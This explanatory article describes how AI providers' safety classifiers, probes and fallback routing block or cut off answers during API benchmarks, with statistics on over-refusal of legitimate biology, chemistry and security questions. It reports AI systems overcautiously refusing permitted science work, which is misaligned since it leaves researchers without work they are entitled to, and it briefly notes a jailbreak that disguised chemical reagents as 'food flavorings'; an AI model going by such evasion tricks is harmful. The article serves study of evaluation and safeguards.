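# How deployed safety filters distort capability tests run through AI providers' APIs

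## What stands between a test question and the model

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their language models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the company's servers and receive text back. Independent evaluators mostly test models through the same production API that paying customers use. They run a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, using a test harness, which is software that sends each question to the model, records the response and scores it. Then they publish the share of correct answers as a measure of how capable the model is.

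AI providers have put filters around their strongest models, mostly to stop people using the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The filters are part of the production API, so benchmark questions go through them too. A harmless question from a graduate chemistry exam can resemble a weapons question closely enough for a filter to block it. The test harness then receives no answer and, unless someone has configured it to handle blocked questions differently, marks the question wrong.

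Evaluators want to measure the *underlying model*, which is the trained model without the provider's filters and routing. But the API gives them the *deployed system* that users get, which combines the underlying model with its safety classifiers, rules for switching to other models, settings and account rules. A *safety classifier* is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and allows or blocks them. A test through the API always measures the deployed system. Whether it also measures the underlying model depends on how often the other parts affected the results.

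### One model under two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some work on building frontier AI models, and "distillation" (training a competing model on Fable 5's answers). Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5 and at first released it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software.

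Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so if they score differently on the same test with the same settings, the safeguards are the obvious explanation. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 on questions that don't trigger its classifiers. When a question does trigger them, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Fable 5's scores are about the same as that model's.

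A score labelled "Mythos 5" could come from more than one configuration, because the name does not always mean the model without any safeguards. Anthropic's page for developers, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes Mythos 5 as lacking the classifiers, but the launch post says the safeguards are lifted "in some areas". For Glasswing partners, those are the cyber safeguards, and for a planned group of biology researchers, the biology and chemistry ones. For the cyber results in the system card, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 with all safeguards off.

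Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards.

### The path of a single question

Suppose an evaluator sends Fable 5 a multiple-choice question from a graduate biology test: which enzyme does a certain virus use to copy its genome? The stages below are a general scheme, and providers combine and order them differently.

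The provider first checks the account that sent the request, using a key that identifies the customer and sometimes an identifier for the individual user. It then either passes the request to the next stage or returns an error instead of an answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Safety checks*, states that a user identifier that the company has blocked gets an error on all future GPT-5 requests, and that an organisation with repeated violations can lose access entirely. For cybersecurity, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models once suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passes set thresholds. If the customer has not given each user an identifier, the whole organisation can lose access. An evaluator who sends several hundred exploit-writing tasks in an afternoon produces traffic that looks much like suspicious activity. If access were revoked halfway through the test, the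 harmless questions later in the queue would fail too.

Some accounts can also qualify for looser filtering. OpenAI lets eligible biology researchers at approved organisations apply for "Trusted Access", so two people could send the same question and meet different filters. Evaluators also withhold some questions entirely. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to expose its private questions on those terms.

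Next, an input classifier checks the text that the model is about to read. If the classifier flags that text, the provider withholds the whole answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected applications, as well as the evaluator's question. In a test that lets the model browse the web, a page it opens could trigger a block even if the original question was harmless.

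If the question passes, the underlying model generates an answer in small pieces of text called tokens. The model may itself decline to help, which is different from a block. As it works, the model also computes intermediate values called internal activations, which some providers monitor, usually with an activation probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines a probe as a small model trained on the hidden states of the model being monitored. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway. In that paper, Google researchers tried to detect cyber-offensive prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

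A probe uses a model's activations to measure how suspicious a conversation is. In Fable 5's cyber safeguards, a probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a second classifier, which is a language model. Their combined outputs determine whether the conversation continues.

A probe has nothing to read until the underlying model has started processing the prompt, so the statement in The Batch's article that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with the system card, at least for cybersecurity. The difference hardly matters for scoring, because the evaluator loses Fable 5's answer either way.

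Filters can also block the model's answer. In Anthropic's earlier design, one classifier read the prompt and another read only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced this with an "exchange classifier", which first assesses the prompt alone and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, each time in the context of the whole conversation. An example in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* shows why the context matters. Some testers had got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and an answer about food flavorings looks harmless unless it is read with the prompt that set up the code.

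At this stage the provider can cut off an answer partway through. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, covers interventions both before any output and during it, and tells developers to discard partial output as incomplete. The answer to the virus question might then contain two sentences of reasoning but no final choice of A, B, C or D.

Longer tasks give the classifiers many more chances to intervene, because a single benchmark item can involve dozens of exchanges with the model. In ExploitBench, for example, a model must build working attacks on known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and has up to 300 turns per attempt. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. By then the underlying model may have done a fair amount of work that a pass-or-fail mark would not show.

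A blocked request may go to a *fallback* model, usually a less capable one, which answers it instead. At launch, Anthropic's own apps did this automatically, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. In the API, the developer has to turn fallback on. So the virus question, if blocked, would get an Opus 4.8 answer in the app and no answer in an API call with default settings. Test harnesses have started to include fallback as an option. Inspect, the harness made by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets users name fallback models, and UK AISI notes in its documentation that only a classifier's decision triggers them.

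The evaluator receives a response containing whatever text the filters did not block and technical fields such as the reason the output stopped and the name of the model that answered.

### Blocks and model refusals

A *block* is an intervention by the deployed system that withholds or cuts off an answer. A *model refusal* is the underlying model's own decision to decline, written as an ordinary answer. With the virus question, the possible non-answers look like this:

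- Block by account rule: the evaluator gets an error message, and so does every later question from the same account.
- Block before the answer: the response arrives normally but has no text in it.
- Block during the answer: the text reads "This virus has an RNA genome, so it needs an enzyme that" and stops.
- Model refusal: the text reads "I can't help with questions about this pathogen." It is a complete sentence and the underlying model wrote it.

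A harness that only checks for the right letter scores all four as zero, even though they are evidence about different things. Switching off the classifiers would remove the classifier blocks but not the model refusal, since the tendency to refuse is part of the trained model. To remove the refusal as well, a developer needs a different version of the model. For part of its biology testing, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 without the usual training against harmful requests.

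Anthropic's developer guide calls a classifier block a "refusal". *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes classifier blocks from cases where the model itself declines, but adds that the API labels both "refusal". This usage is broader than the definition of model refusal above, which covers only plain-text refusals. When an evaluator reports that a model "refused 9% of questions", it is worth checking whether they counted classifier blocks or the model's own refusals.

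### Moderation endpoints

Some providers also offer a classifier as a separate service, which people easily confuse with the filters described above. OpenAI's is the best-known example. A developer sends text or an image to the moderation endpoint and gets back a yes-or-no flag, a list of harm categories and a score for each category, according to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page. The endpoint only labels content, so the developer's own application has to act on the labels, for instance by hiding the content or sending it to a human reviewer. OpenAI can also return the scores alongside a generated answer in the same request, but the application still has to act on them.

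A built-in filter works without any action by the developer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide describes checks that work this way, which the company added with GPT-5 to detect and block hazardous information.

If an evaluator's own software drops every item that a moderation endpoint flags, the evaluator, not the provider, has withheld those answers. Running a benchmark through a moderation endpoint beforehand is probably a poor way to predict which items the production API will block, because the API's filter may use different categories and cut-offs.

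### Why the score becomes hard to read

A *confound* is a factor that affects the result and also varies with the thing under study, so that the two effects get mixed together. In an API test, the score depends on whether the underlying model can answer a question and on whether the safety filters let the question and its answer through, and both vary with the question's subject.

Suppose a test has 50 mathematics questions and 50 biology questions. An older model without filters gets 40 right in each subject, for a total of 80. A newer model would get 45 right in each without filters, for a total of 90, but its filters block 30 of the biology questions. The model answers 18 of the other 20 correctly, so its published score is 45 plus 18, or 63. A reader would wrongly conclude that the new model is worse than the old one and very bad at biology.

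Fable 5's filters blocked some subjects more than others, which is harder to correct for than blocking that lowers every subject's score by about the same proportion. Anthropic said at launch that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, saw it in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly in science questions. The Batch's article reported that Vals AI, another testing company, met refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The average rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on a particular benchmark.

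Filters distort results most in cybersecurity. When Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations on Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests without any fallback, the model made no progress on the evaluations. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, performed better on cyber tasks than any other model Anthropic had evaluated.

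## Why safety classifiers block legitimate science and security questions

A safety classifier scores text by how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a cut-off set by the provider. A harmless question is blocked when the classifier overestimates the danger, or when the cut-off is so low that even a small estimate exceeds it. Both probably happened with biology questions sent to Fable 5.

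### From written rules to a score

Anthropic's classifiers start from a list of rules in plain English, which the company calls a constitution. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), harmful topics include acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, while harmless topics include common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

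The team then prompted a language model to write example questions for these topics, with harmful and harmless answers to each. They used a helpful-only model because one with the usual safety training would have refused to write much of the harmful material. They created more examples by translating and rewording the originals and by wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They also added ordinary harmless text to keep false positives down.

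Finally, they trained language models to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. For the classifier that reads prompts, they wrapped each conversation in instructions ending with "The dialog was" and trained the model to predict what comes next. The probability it assigns to "harmful" can then serve as the score.

The classifier that reads answers has to work while the answer is still being written, so it gives a new score at every token. Suppose a complete answer has *T* tokens, and *y* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. At token *k*, the classifier estimates the probability *p*ₖ that the complete answer will turn out harmful. Training minimises

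*λ* · *L*ₙₜₚ + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₖ), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as *p*ₖ moves away from *y*. *L*ₙₜₚ is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and *λ* sets its weight. By the last quarter of training, *p*ₖ is the highest score the answer has reached so far. This matches how the filter works in use, since the system can't take back a decision to stop an answer. But this score never falls as the answer goes on, so a long worked solution in organic chemistry has hundreds of chances to cross the cut-off, while a one-letter answer has very few.

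Cunningham and colleagues partly addressed this problem in the 2026 successor. While training their activation probe, they averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not get a whole answer flagged. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier model did. In their final system, the probe's score still makes up 55% of the overall score for conversations it passes to a second classifier.

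Training on examples written from the harmless rules also helps the classifier catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained one version without these examples and found that including them improved detection of attacks by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high cut-off to keep false positives tolerable, and a high cut-off lets more attacks through. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available classifier trained in a similar way. Of its roughly 1.26 million training, evaluation and test records, 35% are harmful, 17% are ordinary harmless text, and 48% are harmless requests written to sit close to a forbidden topic.

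### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and one in every 100 ordinary requests is about biology. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the classifier never blocks a harmless request on any other subject.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests missed | Harmless biology requests blocked | All ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 3% | 0.03% |
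| 0.7 | 12% | 15% | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 40% | 0.40% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 75% | 0.75% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the share of harmful requests missed from 30% to 1%, but the classifier then blocks three quarters of harmless biology requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed request could do. A provider that thinks a single miss could contribute to a pandemic will accept blocking many legitimate biology questions.

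The rates in the last column are low at every cut-off. Even at 0.3, the provider can truthfully report that its filter blocks fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. But an evaluator running a biology benchmark sends only biology questions, and so faces the 75% rate. The gap could be even wider in practice, because benchmark questions are usually more technical than those ordinary users ask.

Sharma and colleagues tested many combinations of cut-offs for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within set limits on false positives. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, they allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives in conversations with several turns, and a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they allowed up to 5 extra percentage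 points. None of these limits was specific to graduate science, so the chosen cut-offs could still have a high false-positive rate on graduate science questions.

It did. The table puts their refusal rates next to the later one from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Classifier system | Requests | Refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% |
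| 2025 improved version, chemical-weapons rules | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Same | 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat | 3.4 points more than without classifiers |
| Same | MMLU chemistry | 1.50% |
| Same | GPQA chemistry | 26.05% |
| 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic over one month | 0.05% |

The 0.38 points amount to 19 conversations out of 5,000. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same classifiers blocked more than one chemistry question in four, about 70 times that rate. The subject alone can't explain the difference, because they blocked only 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The GPQA questions are harder, and Sharma and colleagues think judging them may take more knowledge of chemistry than the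 classifiers have. In their tests, larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on science questions at the same level of protection.

A classifier has to use little compute, so it is usually smaller than the model it protects. For example, versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku checked questions on their way to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Benchmarks use questions that are difficult for the strongest models, and a small classifier is most likely to misjudge those questions.

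The prototype refused 44% of all traffic because the team had put robustness first. An improved version, which also used a smaller model, refused about 1.74% under rules that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. Much of the difference came from better training data and new cut-offs, so a high block rate can reflect the provider's priorities more than the limits of the technology.

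### The safety margin

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had a filter that blocked one request in 2,000. Six months later, it gave only an upper limit for Fable 5 of 5% of sessions on average. The two figures can't be compared directly, since a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's filters cover more topics. But Anthropic had also changed what it wanted to block.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are probably fine but that it blocks as a precaution. Its post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its own assessments had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user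 significant help, and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Legitimate and harmful requests are also hard to tell apart in biology. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a common blood pressure drug, researchers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions could describe their work in the same terms, and the classifier's only input is the text.

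The margin is wider for more capable models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for two other models, explains that Claude Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology questions. The more capable Opus 5.5 does, because Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. As a model gets better at biology, its developer has more reason to filter biology, and a test through the API loses more of the answers that would show the improvement.

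### Intended blocks and false positives

A *false positive* is a block on a request that the provider's own policy means to allow. Many blocks on legitimate work don't fit that description. Security and biology are full of *dual-use* work, meaning work that could serve good or harmful ends, and providers block some of it deliberately. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the categories that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to separate:

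- Prohibited uses include ransomware, malware development and the theft of data. Anthropic means to block all of them.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (attacking a system, usually with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic expects to block these until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
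- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" as part of the safety margin.
- Benign uses include debugging, log analysis, patching and security education. Anthropic does not mean to block these, and counts any blocks as likely false positives.

Under this scheme, flagging the 407 ExploitBench attempts was almost certainly intended, because the whole benchmark consists of writing exploits. Blocking a question from a security certification exam would be a false positive. The scheme also treats some similar activities differently. Reverse engineering a piece of malware is benign but debugging it is prohibited, though the classifier receives the same malicious code in both cases.

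Distinguishing false positives from intended blocks helps predict which blocks will go away. Better training can remove false positives, but intended blocks last until the provider changes its policy or gives the evaluator a different kind of access.

Fable 5.1 shows how a change of policy can look like a gain in accuracy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, but later gives the figure as around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic explains that part of the reduction comes from its decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, but doesn't say how much. The old rules intentionally blocked requests to find difficult flaws, and the new rules allow them.

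Blocks can also become more common. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new cyber classifier in the months after launch, it warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The August 2026 biology update

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exemptions for benign uses, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Sharma and colleagues had already tried a small version of this process, finding topics that a classifier wrongly refused and adding them to its rules for harmless content.

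In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference mainly in schoolwork and everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms. Dual-use requests to Fable 5, including ones about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

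The 85% drop in fallbacks does not necessarily apply to a benchmark. Suppose the old filter blocked 90 everyday questions and 10 research questions. If the new filter lets through 85 of the everyday questions and still blocks the rest, fallbacks fall by 85%, but results on a benchmark of research questions don't change. Anthropic's September announcement for Fable 5.1 supports this reading, since it applies the 85% to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine and adds that questions about research and development in the life sciences still go to Anthropic's Opus models.

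As of September 2026, the help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 also lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. That may well be true under Anthropic's definitions. If the policy is to block professional research, a blocked research question counts as a correct decision. The false-positive rate can then be very low even if biologists find the model useless.

### What outside testers measured

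*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is the most detailed test of school and university questions on Fable 5. It has no named author, no date and no sign of peer review, so its numbers deserve some caution. But the design is simple, and it lists the scripts and data files needed to repeat the test.

The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and sent each one separately through Claude Code, asking only for the letter of the answer. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120. Opus 4.8 answered all of them when tested the same way, so the prompts and the software are unlikely to have caused the failures. The table's last column gives the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated here from the published counts.

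| Subject | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics together | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |

The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The lower end of the interval for this subject is the block rate at which 15 blocks in 15 questions would have a probability of 2.5%. That rate is the fifteenth root of 0.025, or about 0.78. Even with only 15 questions, the result is strong evidence that the filter blocked most school biology at the time.

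The write-up also stresses that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but the evidence for this is weaker. The filter let through four of the 30 questions in the two subjects, all of them in virology. If it had blocked questions at random, the four it let through would all have been in the same subject about one time in ten.

The intervals assume that the 15 questions from each subject are a random sample, but the first 15 in a file may not be. The overall block rate of 36% also depends on the mix of subjects. Three of the eight were controls that nobody would expect a filter to block. Across the four subjects with any blocks, the rate was 43 out of 60, or 72%. The write-up counts all 43 blocks as false positives, though 11 were in virology, where Anthropic does mean to restrict some requests. The result for school biology fits the filter that Anthropic described at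 launch much better than the one it described in August.

None of the 15 MMLU computer security questions were blocked, but other reports describe blocks on security work. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reported after launch that security researchers were running into blocks on harmless tasks, among them Valentina Palmiotti, who leads an offensive research team at IBM. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also mentions frequent refusals on security questions. The type of question most likely explains the difference. MMLU questions test textbook knowledge about security, which Anthropic's policy allows, while a working researcher asks the model to act on a system or a piece of code. The anonymous tester suggests a similar explanation. With only 15 questions, however, the true block rate on textbook security could still be as high as 22%.

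Vals AI said the refusals mainly affected its results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU. Terminal-Bench tests practical tasks in a command line, and the other three consist of exam-style questions. All four cover a mix of subjects and none is a test of dangerous knowledge, so evaluators can't avoid the problem just by skipping weapons-related benchmarks.

### LatchBio's tests of Fable 5.1

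The largest outside test covers research work. On the day Fable 5.1 came out, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, published results from 10,552 trajectories. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including every command the model runs. The tasks came from LatchBio's own benchmarks, which cover biological data analysis, drug development and biosecurity.

Fable 5.1 refused all the long tasks and nearly all the tasks in biosecurity and drug development. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, it answered 7 of 100. Anthropic had just advertised its improved biology filter, but had said it would keep redirecting professional research tasks like these.

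The subjects of the refused tasks don't match that policy neatly, though. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens, such as how a virus escapes immunity. It also refused some analyses of human genomes, such as how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug, where LatchBio considered the risk much less clear. Yet it never refused a task about mice, zebrafish or other model organisms, and it rarely refused to write routine code for processing data. People outside Anthropic can't tell with much confidence which refusals the company intended. If it meant to block all life-science research, it should have blocked the mouse studies. If it meant to block only dangerous fields such as virology and toxicology, the human genome refusals look like false positives.

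LatchBio ran the tasks in two test harnesses, Claude Code and Pi, and Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi on every benchmark. The largest gap was on SpatialBench-Verified, where it refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. The subject of the questions can't explain this gap, because the benchmark and model were the same. A harness adds its own instructions to each task and determines what the model reads and in what order, so the classifiers probably received different text. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so Pi doesn't trigger more refusals for every model.

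In biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost at once, and LatchBio suspects that the classifier that checks the prompt caused them. In its other benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work. By then, the median attempt had produced about 1,900 tokens of output and run four commands. In 40% of these attempts, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on gene activity in single cells. The task description may therefore have been acceptable, and something in the data or in the model's analysis of it may have triggered the block. Screening only the wording of the questions in advance would miss these cases.

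LatchBio wrote the benchmarks itself, and nobody has peer-reviewed the results. It doesn't report an overall refusal rate, and its 10,552 attempts include repeated attempts at the same tasks. It also counts every non-answer as a refusal and infers the cause from the timing, so some refusals may have come from the model itself rather than a safety filter. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain refusal rates near 100% on whole benchmarks.

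### Models from other companies

Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, partly because it has published a lot about its filters, but other companies filter the same subjects. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a two-stage design for biology. A fast classifier checks only whether the text is about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines the text that the first one flags. In such a system, every question in a biology benchmark should reach the second stage, so the block rate depends almost entirely on where OpenAI sets that stage's cut-off.

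*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison between companies. The team wrote 47 groups of three prompts about protein design, with the same task but a different target in each prompt of a group. One group asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates. The team sent all 141 prompts five times to each of 19 models from companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and three other language models judged the responses.

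On identical prompts, outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 78 after adjusting for the small number of models. A model's country of origin did not predict its refusals.

Weidener and colleagues think the access path explains the Anthropic result better than the models' weights do. The judges gave 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals the same reason code, which suggests a few stock messages. In a smaller test with five models, the team also tried four other versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a question. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. A filter outside the model would produce such steady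 rates, but so would very consistent refusal training, and the study can't distinguish between the two. It also took place in May 2026, before Fable 5 existed.

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a system is good at spotting danger. Weidener and colleagues measured how well systems separate risky prompts from harmless ones using Youden's J, which here is the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. Perfect separation scores 1, and refusing everything scores 0. In the invented table above, J would be 0.73 at a cut-off of 0.7 and 0.24 at a cut-off of 0.3, although the lower cut-off catches more harmful requests. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J in the study, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use prompts, so it was apparently refusing more harmless ones.

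Half of the 18 frontier models in the study sometimes gave hedged, partial help on the riskiest prompts. Counting only refusals classifies these responses as answers, though they may be much worse than what the model could have written.

Weidener and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In a test by Noever and McKee, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. In a protein-design study by Cai and colleagues, three of six frontier models refused every task.

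Refusals can block even work meant to prevent harm. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which language models screened 200 biological sequences for danger, of which 100 were stand-ins for toxins and 100 were harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, and Opus 4.8 declined 71 and 18. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of the 200, and a DeepSeek model declined none of the 141 in its incomplete run. The published counts don't show whether a filter or the model itself caused each refusal, and an evaluator needs the raw responses to find out.

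## How a block appears in the response and in the test log

Every API response comes with an HTTP status code, a number that shows whether the request succeeded. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean the provider rejected the request, and codes in the 500s mean something failed on the provider's side. A successful response also has a field that gives the reason the model stopped writing, such as finishing its answer or reaching a length limit. Some providers call this field the stop reason and others the finish reason.

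An API can report a block as an error or as a successful response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says that a classifier block returns a successful response with status 200 and the stop reason `refusal`. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which hosts OpenAI's models, a rejected prompt produces an error, while a filtered answer produces a successful response with the finish reason `content_filter`, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

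How OpenAI signals a block depends on the interface and the type of risk. For the Responses API, OpenAI's *Get a model response* lists policy errors such as `bio_policy` and a separate label for answers that a content filter left incomplete. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* adds the error `cyber_policy`. OpenAI's *Chat* lists a finish reason for filtered content in the older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes another error, for AI agents that appear to be doing something their users didn't intend, such as deleting data.

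Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* covers a filter for images sent to the Claude models that Google hosts. The table's values for Google's own Gemini models are from 2025 and may have changed since.

| Service | Signal | Arrives as | What it blocks | Can it also mark a model refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | stop reason `refusal` | Success (200) | Input or output | Anthropic's accounts conflict |
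| OpenAI Responses API | error `bio_policy` | Error | Not specified | No |
| OpenAI Responses API | incomplete reason `content_filter` | Incomplete response | Output | No |
| OpenAI API, cyber checks | error `cyber_policy` | Error, sometimes mid-answer | Input, output or all requests from an account | No |
| OpenAI API, agent monitoring | error `misalignment_policy_violation` | Error (403), sometimes mid-answer | Input or output | No |
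| OpenAI Chat Completions | finish reason `content_filter` | Success | Output | No |
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | error `content_filter` | Error (400) | Input | No |
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | finish reason `content_filter` | Success (200) | Output | No |
| Claude on Google Cloud, images only | block reason `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | Success (200) | Input | No |
| Gemini API (2025) | block reasons such as `SAFETY` and `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | Success | Input | No |
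| Gemini API (2025) | finish reasons `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and `RECITATION` | Success | Output | No |

`RECITATION` means that the answer reproduced existing text too closely, so it has more to do with copyright than with danger.

### Reading the signals

It isn't clear whether Anthropic's `refusal` stop reason always means a classifier block. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases: a classifier block has the stop reason `refusal`, an input that fails validation gets a 400 error, and a model refusal arrives as ordinary text. But according to Bricken and colleagues, the `refusal` label covers the model's own refusals too. The token count can sometimes settle the question, because the model can't have written a refusal if the response has no text and zero output tokens.

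Anthropic also names the policy area behind a block. Its developer guide lists the categories cyber, biology, frontier AI development, "general harms" and "reasoning extraction". The category can also be null, which means the block fits none of them. A harness that detects blocks by looking for a category would miss these blocks, so it should check the stop reason instead.

The reasoning category could affect tests on harmless subjects. It covers requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, including prompts that tell it to fill in a "scratchpad" section first or return a "reasoning" field with its result. Evaluators have often used prompts like these because models used to do better when they wrote out their working. A mathematics benchmark with such a prompt could therefore trigger blocks unrelated to its questions. If the log includes the category, the evaluator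 can see that the prompt caused the block and ask for a short explanation instead, which Anthropic allows.

OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error has two possible meanings. For organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it can mean that the company blocked this one request. For other organisations, it means that OpenAI has temporarily revoked access to the model, so harmless requests will fail too. An evaluator can tell which by sending an easy arithmetic question straight afterwards. The OpenAI reference lists 21 error codes for a failed response but omits `cyber_policy`, so a harness written from that list alone might file these blocks under unknown errors. The list includes `invalid_prompt` with no explanation of what makes a prompt invalid, so the accompanying message is worth saving.

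OpenAI's agent monitor can automatically stop a Responses API conversation that uses certain features for long conversations, such as reasoning saved between calls. Without those features, the monitor can send alerts but doesn't stop the conversation, and it doesn't cover Chat Completions at all. Two evaluators could therefore run the same agent benchmark on the same model and get this error in only one of the tests.

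OpenAI's APIs return model refusals in a separate entry from the answer text. This makes refusals easy to count, but a test harness that reads only the answer text might find nothing and record an empty answer.

On Azure, one request can ask for several answers, each with its own finish reason, so a harness that checks only the first could overlook a block on the second. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft returns the answer unfiltered, with an error note inside a response that otherwise looks normal. During an outage, part of a test would therefore run without the filter. Microsoft's documentation isn't entirely consistent about filtered answers. Another page, on default safety policies, says that blocked prompts and blocked answers both return an error. A harness for Azure should therefore be able to recognize a blocked answer from either an error or a finish reason.

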